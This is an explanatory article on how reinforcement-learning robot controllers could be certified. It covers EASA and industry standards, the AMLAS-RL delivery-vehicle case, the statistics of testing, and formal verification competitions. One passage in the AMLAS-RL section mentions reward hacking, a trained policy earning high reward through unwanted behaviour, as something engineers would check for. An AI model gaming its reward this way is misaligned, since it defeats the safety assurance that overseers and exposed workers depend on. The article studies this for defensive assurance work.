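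mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the draft's opening chapters, gives some details. For Level 3, EASA describes two substitutes for a person who watches continuously. One is remote oversight, in which somebody steps in when the system raises an alert. The other is delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system takes over the watching. On training, the draft puts scenarios next to data as something an applicant must show to be correct, complete and representative. This suits reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed data set to inspect and the robot generates its own experience in scenarios that the developers design.

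According to mefby, EASA also treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. When nobody can trace an output to a rule, the applicant can at least show that the output occurred under conditions the system was declared able to handle. This is a weak substitute, since a cart can hit a worker on a dry, level, well-lit floor well within its declared domain. Under another idea in the draft, EASA might reduce the burden directly by lowering the required assurance level one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

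EASA's rulemaking is less advanced than its guidance. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as the response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that reinforcement learning is to follow. The gap seems to be due to timing, since the rules build on Issue 02, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work. A company that trains a flight controller by reinforcement learning can therefore read Proposed Issue 03 for EASA's current thinking, but NPA 2025-07 contains no specifications for that method.

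Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft in late 2026, with publication due on 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the joint committee. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had given a target of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, up to level C, and the committee plans to include reinforcement learning in the second. EUROCAE expects to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, so a standard that covers it is unlikely before then.

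It is not settled how much weight evidence about training should carry. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that the FAA is concerned that the standard emphasizes the development process rather than the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

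In practice the FAA has looked at both how a network was trained and how it performs in tests. Collins replaced a conventional calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network that advises the pilot, and chose a level D function so that a mistake would do little harm. To get the method of compliance approved, Collins gave the FAA a description of the training data and procedure as well as test results. The FAA's concern still seems reasonable, because a maker can document its training perfectly and still produce a network that brakes too late.

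### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

Researchers at the University of York have adapted their AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) for reinforcement learning. The original guidance explains how to build a safety case around a component trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the new version, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and it should spend little time in eight zones that could damage its load.

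The first stage takes safety requirements from a hazard analysis. The team found that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, would put the goods at substantial risk, and that staff who recover a damaged vehicle would be in danger. It set three requirements:

- the vehicle reaches the target before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions;
- it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones;
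- it collides with the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

These limits are very lax for a real warehouse, but they are specific enough to check.

In the second stage, the engineers translate the requirements into terms that developers can use. Little translation was needed here because the policy controls the whole vehicle. The team did mark breaches of the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as violations, and noted that these limits conflict with reaching the target quickly. Imrie and colleagues explain that developers can either subtract a penalty for violations from the reward or keep violations separate and limit their expected total, using a constrained Markov decision process. They chose the penalty for the vehicle.

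AMLAS-RL differs most from the original method in the third stage, which deals with data. Since there is no finished data set to approve, the team writes a training plan, a test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that a separate team keeps hidden from the developers. The team also has to justify the simulator, which should reproduce the real physics and cover the operating environment. The case skips this justification by assuming the simulator matches the vehicle's world perfectly. Its training plan placed all objects at random and called for an initial 500 training runs.

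In the fourth stage, the developers trained the policy and ran 1,000 test missions, which it passed. In the fifth, the verification team ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 missions to estimate how likely the vehicle was to move from one coarse state to another, such as from outside an unsafe zone to inside it. Model-checking software used these estimates to calculate the probability of each outcome.

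| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification missions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Unsafe zones: at most 20 timesteps (average shown) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and the paper recommends returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. The separate verification plan revealed these failures after the developers' own tests had found nothing wrong.

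The test results are less conclusive than a simple pass or fail implies. A policy with a true success rate of 60 per cent would score 57.6 per cent or less in about a quarter of such sets of 250 missions. One with a true rate of 59 per cent, which is too low, would match or beat the developers' 60.2 per cent about as often. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team checked the average across missions. An average of 15.5 timesteps could come from three missions with none and a fourth with 62.

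The vehicle never reached the sixth stage, deployment. In this stage, engineers test the whole delivery system and log the events that lead to each failure. They would also look for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. The vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. If the log showed unsafe actions, the engineers might add a shield that replaces them with a predefined safe action.

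Imrie and colleagues argue that safe training methods are not enough for assurance, because they do not cover the whole life cycle. An algorithm can respect a limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones without anyone having shown that 20 is the right number or that the simulator resembles the warehouse. They did not test this argument by training a constrained policy for comparison, but their results support it, although they do not point this out. On random missions the policy averaged under 16 timesteps in unsafe zones and collided less than 8 per cent of the time, so it would already have met a constrained algorithm's limits of 20 timesteps and 10 per cent. Its weakness appeared only when it started near the obstacle, so fixing it would require changing the training plan, for example by including more of those starts or giving them a separate limit.

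### From the hazard to the training objective

A constraint still gives the assessor something that a penalty does not. The reward in the York case subtracts 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Neither number comes from the hazard analysis, and the limits of 20 timesteps and 10 per cent appear nowhere in the reward. An assessor who asks why a collision costs exactly as much as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone can only learn that the developers chose it. In constrained form, the same task would be to

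maximise expected progress towards the target,
subject to E[timesteps in unsafe zones] ≤ 20 and P(collision) ≤ 0.1.

The assessor can now trace both limits to the requirements, and the first further back to the finding about damaged goods. Because the limit is written down, the assessor can also see that the constraint restricts the average over missions, while the requirement applies to each mission. The assessor can then ask for a stricter formulation.

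The published case shows why this kind of review is useful. The printed formula subtracts the cost from the reward but gives the costs as negative numbers, so a collision would add 10 points to the vehicle's reward. The formulas for model checking also swap the codes for arrival and collision, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. These are probably slips in the write-up, since the trained vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle. A constraint can contain the same kind of slip, but a reviewer can find it by comparing a few lines of text, which is far easier than finding its effect among thousands of weights.

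For the warehouse cart, the chain would start with the hazard of hitting a person, which leads to the safe-distance requirement. The training objective then limits the expected number of timesteps in which the cart breaks that requirement, and the tests count such timesteps too. If the hazard analysis later adds a term for people who walk towards the cart, the maker knows which line of the objective to change before retraining. This restores part of the traceability that the cart lost when a network replaced its hand-written code. However, the chain does not extend to the network's 4,417 weights. Training can fail to meet a correctly stated limit, so the maker still has to show by testing or proof that the finished network keeps the cart at a safe distance.

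## How much can testing prove?

Suppose the maker freezes the cart's network, runs the cart among people and counts dangerous failures, meaning every time it breaks the safe-distance rule. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

After T hours without a failure, the maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/T (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*). Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a cart with a failure rate above 3/T would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, not that this cart is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

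### How many hours it takes

Showing that a rate is below one in a million hours takes 3 million hours of testing, or about 3.4 years with 100 carts running day and night. For scale, the table applies the same calculation to the ISO 13849 performance levels, using limits from IFA (2017), a German institute for occupational safety.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time with 100 robots running continuously |
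|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 1.1 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |

The limits apply only to random hardware failures, so they are a comparison for the network rather than a rule it must meet. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the standard's section on software contains no specific requirements for AI. Still, an assessor who holds the cart's relays to level d will presumably want to know why its network is allowed to fail more often.

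Robots that meet the limit can also fail the test. A cart with a true rate of one failure per million hours has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the limit. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours, provided the maker doesn't retrain the network to fix the failure, because retraining produces a different network.

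The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, found that showing their reliability by test driving would take millions of miles and possibly billions. One of their calculations came to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars. In a mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called this silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a regulator has to decide before such a fleet is on the road. The warehouse cart has the same problem. In normal use, 10,000 carts would pass 3 million hours within a month, but the workers around them would already be exposed to the risk.

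### When the hours do not count

The calculation assumes that test conditions match later use, and Ladkin applies this assumption strictly. In one of his cases, a company wants to run a safety function on an operating system with about 100 million logged hours without failure, and the formula requires only 30 million. He still concludes that the claim is nearly infeasible to establish, because no one can show that the future sequence of inputs will have the same distribution as the past one. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

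Ladkin also requires perfect failure detection. If the cart comes 10 cm too close to a worker, the log has to record it even if the worker doesn't notice.

Encounters with people are a better unit than hours for testing the cart, since an hour in an empty aisle doesn't test whether it stops for people. If ten people an hour cross its path, 3 million hours contain 30 million encounters. A test team that staged an encounter every 30 seconds would complete that many in 250,000 hours. But the formula treats every trial as independent, and staged encounters resemble each other. Thirty million passes by the same dummy in the same vest would provide far less evidence than 30 million independent trials.

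Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming that tests are independent can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they report that a run of tests without failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a run with a few failures. A plausible reason is that unbroken success may mean the tests repeat each other.

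Finally, the test hours are evidence only for the software version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states. A maker who retrains the cart for smoother cornering can't simply carry the 3 million hours over to the new network.

### Replacing hours with assumptions

Simulation is the obvious way to reduce the hours of real-world testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Replacing real hours with simulated ones assumes that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the robot fail.

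A small number of real trials can check that assumption. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the tester estimates the failure rate from many simulated runs, repeats a few of them on the real robot, and corrects the estimate by the average difference between the pairs. If the simulator predicts well, the resulting confidence interval is narrower than one from the real trials alone. But the correction is also an estimate. Even if 300 real runs all agree with their simulated versions, the simulator and the robot could still disagree in up to 1 per cent of cases, by the same rule of 3/T. That margin is small enough for comparing two policies that drop a tenth of their parcels, but far too large for a safety function.

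A tester can also search for failures deliberately, which engineers call falsification. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, that failed about once in 2,800 runs, so nearly every run in uniform testing would succeed. The researchers trained a small network on the outcomes of earlier runs to score how risky a situation is. Their procedure scores 10,000 candidate pieces of terrain and picks the risky ones more often, while leaving every candidate some chance of selection. They used the failures for further training and cut failure rates by 59 to 67 per cent in their walking and manipulation tasks.

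Searching for failures is clearly useful to a developer. It is less useful to a certifier, because a search that finds none gives no failure rate unless one assumes it would have found any that exist. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

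Importance sampling lets a tester use a targeted search to estimate the probability of failure. The tester makes dangerous cases more common than they are in use, then gives each failure proportionally less weight. Say one encounter in 10,000 combines a dusty floor with a heavy load, the cart fails in 1 per cent of those, and it never fails otherwise. Its true failure probability is one in a million encounters, so ordinary testing would take about a million encounters to produce one failure. If half the tests use the dusty floor and heavy load, 10,000 tests, a hundredth as many, produce about 50 failures. The combination is 5,000 times too common in these tests, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is (50/5,000)/10,000, or one in a million.

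This works only if the tester knows how often each case occurs in use. If dusty floors with heavy loads actually make up one encounter in 1,000, the true failure probability is ten times higher than estimated, and the test results would not show the error.

An estimate also isn't yet a guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues derived one that holds for a finite number of tests N. With probability at least 1 − β,

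failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest weight any test can have. In the cart example, W is about 2 because ordinary encounters are half as common in the tests as in use, so each counts double. With 10,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, Z is 0.000001 and the second term is even smaller, but the last term is 0.0017, so the guaranteed bound is about 1,700 times the estimate.

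The formula is somewhat loose, but most of this gap is unavoidable. The tester ran only 5,000 ordinary encounters, and 5,000 successes cannot rule out a failure probability of 3 in 5,000. Oversampling the dusty floor saves tests only if the tester may assume that everything else is safe. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take 17 million tests, while ordinary testing needs 3 million without a failure.

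The bound works better where failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that must brake behind another. They calculated a set of starting states that would be safe if the car braked at 8 m/s², then simulated the car braking at only 3 m/s². With importance sampling, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

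### Credit for what is already known

No assessor starts from complete ignorance, and Zhao and colleagues show how much earlier evidence can be worth. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a probability θ that the robot already meets an ambitious goal, a failure rate of at most ε. The method assumes the worst about everything the assessor left unstated, so a robot that misses the goal has a rate just above p, the limit the maker wants to show. The odds in favour of the robot start at θ/(1 − θ), and each failure-free hour multiplies them by about e^(p−ε). For 95 per cent confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, which takes

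T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε) hours.

For the cart, let p be one in a million and ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand needs about 750,000 failure-free hours instead of 3 million, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 5.2 million. Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for self-driving cars that must match human drivers' rate of fatal accidents. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Strong prior confidence reduces this to 69 million, and weak prior confidence raises it to 476 million.

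The safety case now relies on θ in place of the missing test hours, so θ needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved safe after long use. They also mention backing up the learned system with simple conventional safety systems. Constraint-aware training could in principle raise θ too, but the maker would need to know how often policies trained that way have met their goal in the field, and a new method has no such record.

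Salako and Zhao found that, under this method, testing is futile without enough initial confidence in the system, because good results eventually lower that confidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate. They stress that the worst case depends on the claim being assessed, so an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

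The method can also estimate how much testing a retrained system needs. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99 per cent certainty, it needs about 19 million. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met an ambitious goal but has only the weaker assurance that the new one is probably no worse. Retraining may change all of a network's weights, so 99 per cent certainty seems hard to justify without fresh evidence.

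### Bounds from sampled trajectories

These calculations take the policy as given. Training could also produce a policy for which the same number of tests supports a stronger claim. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) tried this in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, using two simulated systems: CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Ant, a four-legged walker.

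The researchers trained a policy for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network learned to compress the camera images into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations lie close together. They then recorded 1,000 trajectories, labelled each whole trajectory safe or unsafe, and fitted two boundaries in the compressed space. The strict boundary encloses states from which the policy is very likely to stay safe, and the looser one also includes states where safety is less certain. Each boundary comes with a bound on the probability of a violation.

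The samples provide the least information about the states between the two boundaries. Prashant and Easwaran generated examples of such states, looked up which starting positions had led to similar ones, and trained for another 100,000 episodes from those positions. They then recalculated the bounds, with a stated 0.1 per cent risk that the bounds are wrong.

| | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the first training phase | 11–41% | 21–48% |
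| After training on generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| After ordinary PPO training instead | 20–45% | 21–43% |

*Lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.*

Ordinary training for the same additional time left the bounds wide, so the choice of scenarios seems to explain the narrower bounds. An existing method, curriculum adversarial training, came close, with 9 to 24 per cent on Ant and 10 to 19 per cent on CartPole. The task reward also rose, so the policies did not become safer by doing less.

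The guarantee assumes that trajectories in use follow the same distribution as the sampled ones. Prashant and Easwaran's short formula for the bounds also looks too optimistic when violations are rare. For a boundary with two adjustable parameters and 1,000 trajectories without a violation, it gives 0.5 per cent, while the theorem it is meant to follow from gives about 0.9 per cent.

Either way, these bounds are far above the failure rates that machinery standards allow. If a run lasted one minute, a 15 per cent chance of a violation would mean nine violations an hour, or nine million times the limit for level d. Not every violation in a simulator corresponds to a dangerous failure, but allowing for that hardly closes the gap. Better training alone cannot close it either, because even if a policy were flawless, 1,000 one-minute runs would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails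 in fewer than 3 runs in 1,000. Showing that it meets level d this way would take 180 million such runs without a failure.

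## Why is a mathematical proof about a learned controller expensive?

Testing only samples the situations a robot might meet, so ruling out rare failures takes millions of runs. A mathematical proof covers every situation in a stated set. Formal verification could in principle show that the warehouse cart's network brakes in time at every distance up to 10 m and every speed up to 2 m/s, including untested combinations. The network is a fixed formula with 4,417 known numbers, so the software that attempts the proof has all the information it needs. The proof is expensive because the software may have to check many cases, and because expressing "brakes in time" mathematically takes work.

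### One decision or a whole journey

The simplest proofs are about the network alone. For the cart, an engineer might want to show that whenever d ≤ v²/4 + 0.5, the network commands full braking. The engineer gives the network, the permitted inputs and the condition on the output to a verifier, which is software that looks for a proof. The verifier proves the condition, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

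A proof about the network alone covers a single decision. Whether the cart keeps its distance also depends on how it moves after each command and what its sensors then measure. A closed-loop proof covers the network and a model of the cart's motion together, over many control steps. A certifier needs this kind of proof because the safe-distance requirement applies to the cart, not to its network. It is much harder because it has to bound the network's output again at every step.

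### Bounds and splits on two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise puts out zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them make up this small network:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

At least one of the neurons always outputs zero, and the other outputs the absolute value of x, so f(x) never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer needs a proof that f(x) is at most 1.5.

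Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but doesn't prove the claim, because the calculation doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from both reaching 1 at once.

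The verifier can now split the input at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the first outputs x, so the sum is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second outputs −x, so the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover all inputs, which proves the claim.

Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and the sum is 1, so linear bounds prove the claim without a split. Linear bounds aren't always tight enough. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same range, but the best bound from straight lines is 0.75, so the verifier has to split to prove that the function stays below 0.6.

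Branch and bound combines these operations:

1. The verifier tries out inputs that look likely to break the condition, and stops if one does.
2. It computes bounds for the whole input set, and stops if they prove the condition.
3. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, meaning one that could be on or off within the set, and treats the two possibilities as separate cases. If the network has few inputs, it may split an input range instead.
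4. It computes new bounds for each case, drops the cases that are now proved, and splits the rest again until none are left or time runs out.

### Why the cases multiply

Once the verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the cart's network has 128 hidden neurons, so there could be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. A computer that checked a billion a second would need around 10²² years to check them all.

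The cart is far from this worst case because it has only two inputs, distance and speed. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of those inputs, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With 12 inputs, the same layer could have about 4 trillion pieces, so the number of sensors can matter as much as the number of neurons.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a condition is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows of a method that quickly decides every case. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of famously hard problems.

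One of those problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network that subtracts the outputs of all such neurons from 1 reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Values between 0 and 1 could also produce this result without being a valid true/false assignment, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x. This sum is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero can therefore solve 3-SAT.

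Evidence of a violation fits on one line, and any laboratory can reproduce the violation. In general, no comparably short evidence is known for the absence of violations, so an assessor has to trust the verifier or check a record of cases that may be enormous.

### How far verifiers get with the network alone

Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to typical difficulty, so the best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each tool ran on a cloud server of similar cost, usually with one graphics card. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

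| Subject of the questions | Network | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT problems written as networks | up to 100 inputs | 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 inputs | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Object recognition when the camera moves slightly | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights | 3.5 minutes | 99 of 100 |
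| Image recognition with altered pixels (VGG-16) | 138 million weights | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 weights | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | 7-layer convolutional networks | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

Verification has become much faster. The ACAS Xu questions originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds. It also solved every 3-SAT problem it was given, so NP-completeness doesn't rule out verifying a particular network.

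The winner's 94 per cent is still a poor forecast for a new robot. Nearly a third of the questions come from one set, about classifying sentences with a network of 128 hidden neurons, and the winner solved all of them. Without that set, the winner's share is 91 per cent. The participants also vote on which sets count in the main track. Only two tools proved any of the quadrotor questions, which are the closest to robotics.

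A network's size doesn't alone determine what can be proved about it. Proofs succeeded for a network with 138 million weights but often failed for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The range of inputs matters at least as much. In the questions about camera movement, the camera shifts by only around a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera moves further than that when the robot drives over a small bump. Proofs about such small changes around one image are useful for checking a classifier's robustness, but they don't cover everything a robot may see.

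Computing time is cheap. The time limits in the main track add up to 132 hours per tool, on a type of server that rents for a few dollars an hour. The tools may also be getting cheaper to build. Two people built Vibecheck in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code, and it came second, with 3,108 questions settled and no wrong answers.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, including the winner, which gave one. The rules deduct 150 points for an error and award 10 for a correct answer, but the penalty catches only errors that somebody can expose. On the vision transformers, a tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winner reported 123. Act's proofs may all be correct, but the designers of this question set had removed most of the questions with violations beforehand, and they warn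 that the set may not reveal a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition. Until tools supply such proofs, a certifier has to assess the verifier as well as the robot.

### Adding time

One way to cover a whole journey is to copy the network once per control step and connect the copies through the equations of motion. Fifty copies of the cart's network make a single network of 6,400 neurons, so the number of cases multiplies again.

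Most closed-loop tools compute reachable sets. They start from a set of possible states, bound the network's commands for that set, and use the equations of motion to calculate a new set that is certain to contain every state the robot could be in one step later. If none of the sets overlaps with the unsafe states, the robot is safe for the period the sets cover. But each set is a little larger than necessary, and the next step starts from that enlarged set.

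Suppose the network halves the cart's speed at every step, and the speed starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. After one step, the speed is between 0.5 and 0.6. A crude tool treats the speed and the reduction, which is also between 0.5 and 0.6, as independent. It therefore pairs the highest speed with the smallest reduction and the lowest speed with the largest, which gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7. That is 50% wider than the starting range, although the true range has halved in width. After ten steps the computed range is more than 11 m/s wide, even though the cart has almost stopped. Good tools track much of how the reduction depends on the speed, which slows this growth but rarely stops it.

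Cutting the starting set into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does when applicants to EASA check their data coverage. Splitting each of a quadrotor's twelve state variables into ten ranges produces a trillion boxes, and checking them at a millisecond each would take more than 30 years.

A sister competition tests closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 control tasks, in which no controller has more than a thousand neurons. In one task, which closely resembles the cart, a network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a car at a safe distance when the car in front slows down. All four tools proved that it does so for five seconds of driving, and each took at most four seconds to complete the proof.

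Other tasks were much harder:

- **Quadrotor.** A controller with 192 neurons has to reach a set height and stay near it, over a period of five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six directions.
- **Pole on a cart.** The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps in ten seconds. Only CORA found a proof, after its developers had cut each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width. This leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set.
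- **Spacecraft docking.** The controller has two layers of 256 neurons. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", and no tool has solved the full task. Sasaki and colleagues put this down to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on distance in a non-linear way.

The 12 tasks come in 23 variants. CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21 of them, counting CORA's reduced version of the pole task, and a third of those were settled by counterexamples. The tasks are small, though, and the returning tools settled essentially the same ones as in 2025. JuliaReach became faster, cutting one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Closed-loop verification seems to be advancing much more slowly than verification of networks alone.

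### A spacecraft with 40 neurons

The docking task had already occupied researchers for some time. In 2024 Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, took a different approach, which avoids following the spacecraft step by step. Their controllers typically needed at least 50 steps to dock, too many to copy the network for each. They trained a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state, and had a verifier check these conditions:

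- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is larger than β.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε.

V starts at or below β and only falls, so the spacecraft can never reach an unsafe state. V also has a lowest possible value, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. A proof about a single step therefore covers a flight of any length.

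The drawback is that the researchers have to find V. They trained two neural networks together, a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and V with two layers of 30. The verifier, Marabou, then searched for states that violated the conditions, and the researchers added points near those states to the training data and trained again. They repeated this until Marabou found no violations or 12 hours had passed.

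The experiments used five starting areas, the smallest extending 1 m from the target in each direction and the largest 5 m. Each method had five runs per area. The basic method succeeded in one run out of 25, on the smallest area. An improved version, with the values of V fixed in advance for goal states and unsafe states, succeeded on areas up to 3 m, where two of its five runs succeeded. At 4 and 5 m, every run hit the time limit.

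Mandal and colleagues then built a chain of controllers, each steering the spacecraft into an area that the previous proof covers. Five links extended the starting area to 11 m in about 5.7 hours. That time counts only the fastest of five runs at each link, so the total computing time was considerably longer. The original task starts up to 150 m away.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, a companion paper by the same team (Mandal, Amir and colleagues), describes the approaches the team had to change. The team started with the original network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, but verification took too long and found counterexamples for many regions. It cut each layer to 20 neurons and changed the training so that the spacecraft flew more directly. It then tried to prove that the spacecraft eventually heads for the target, which meant dividing the state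 space into 71 regions. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. A developer budgeting for a proof can't easily tell in advance which regions will be slow.

The team also divided the state space into a grid of cells and used Marabou to determine which cells the spacecraft could reach from which. The resulting map contained loops, and every cell had a path that led out of the grid. At least some of these paths were artefacts, because the craft may be able to get from cell A to one point in cell B, and from a different point in B to cell C, without being able to get from A to C. Smaller cells did not remove the loops, and the team gave up on the method.

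### The gap to current robots

These examples are small compared with the networks in current robots. The quadrotor controller from the competition has about 9,300 weights. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements, has about 7 billion, roughly 750,000 times as many. It is also a transformer, the type of network that the verifiers had trouble with at a hundred-thousandth of that size.

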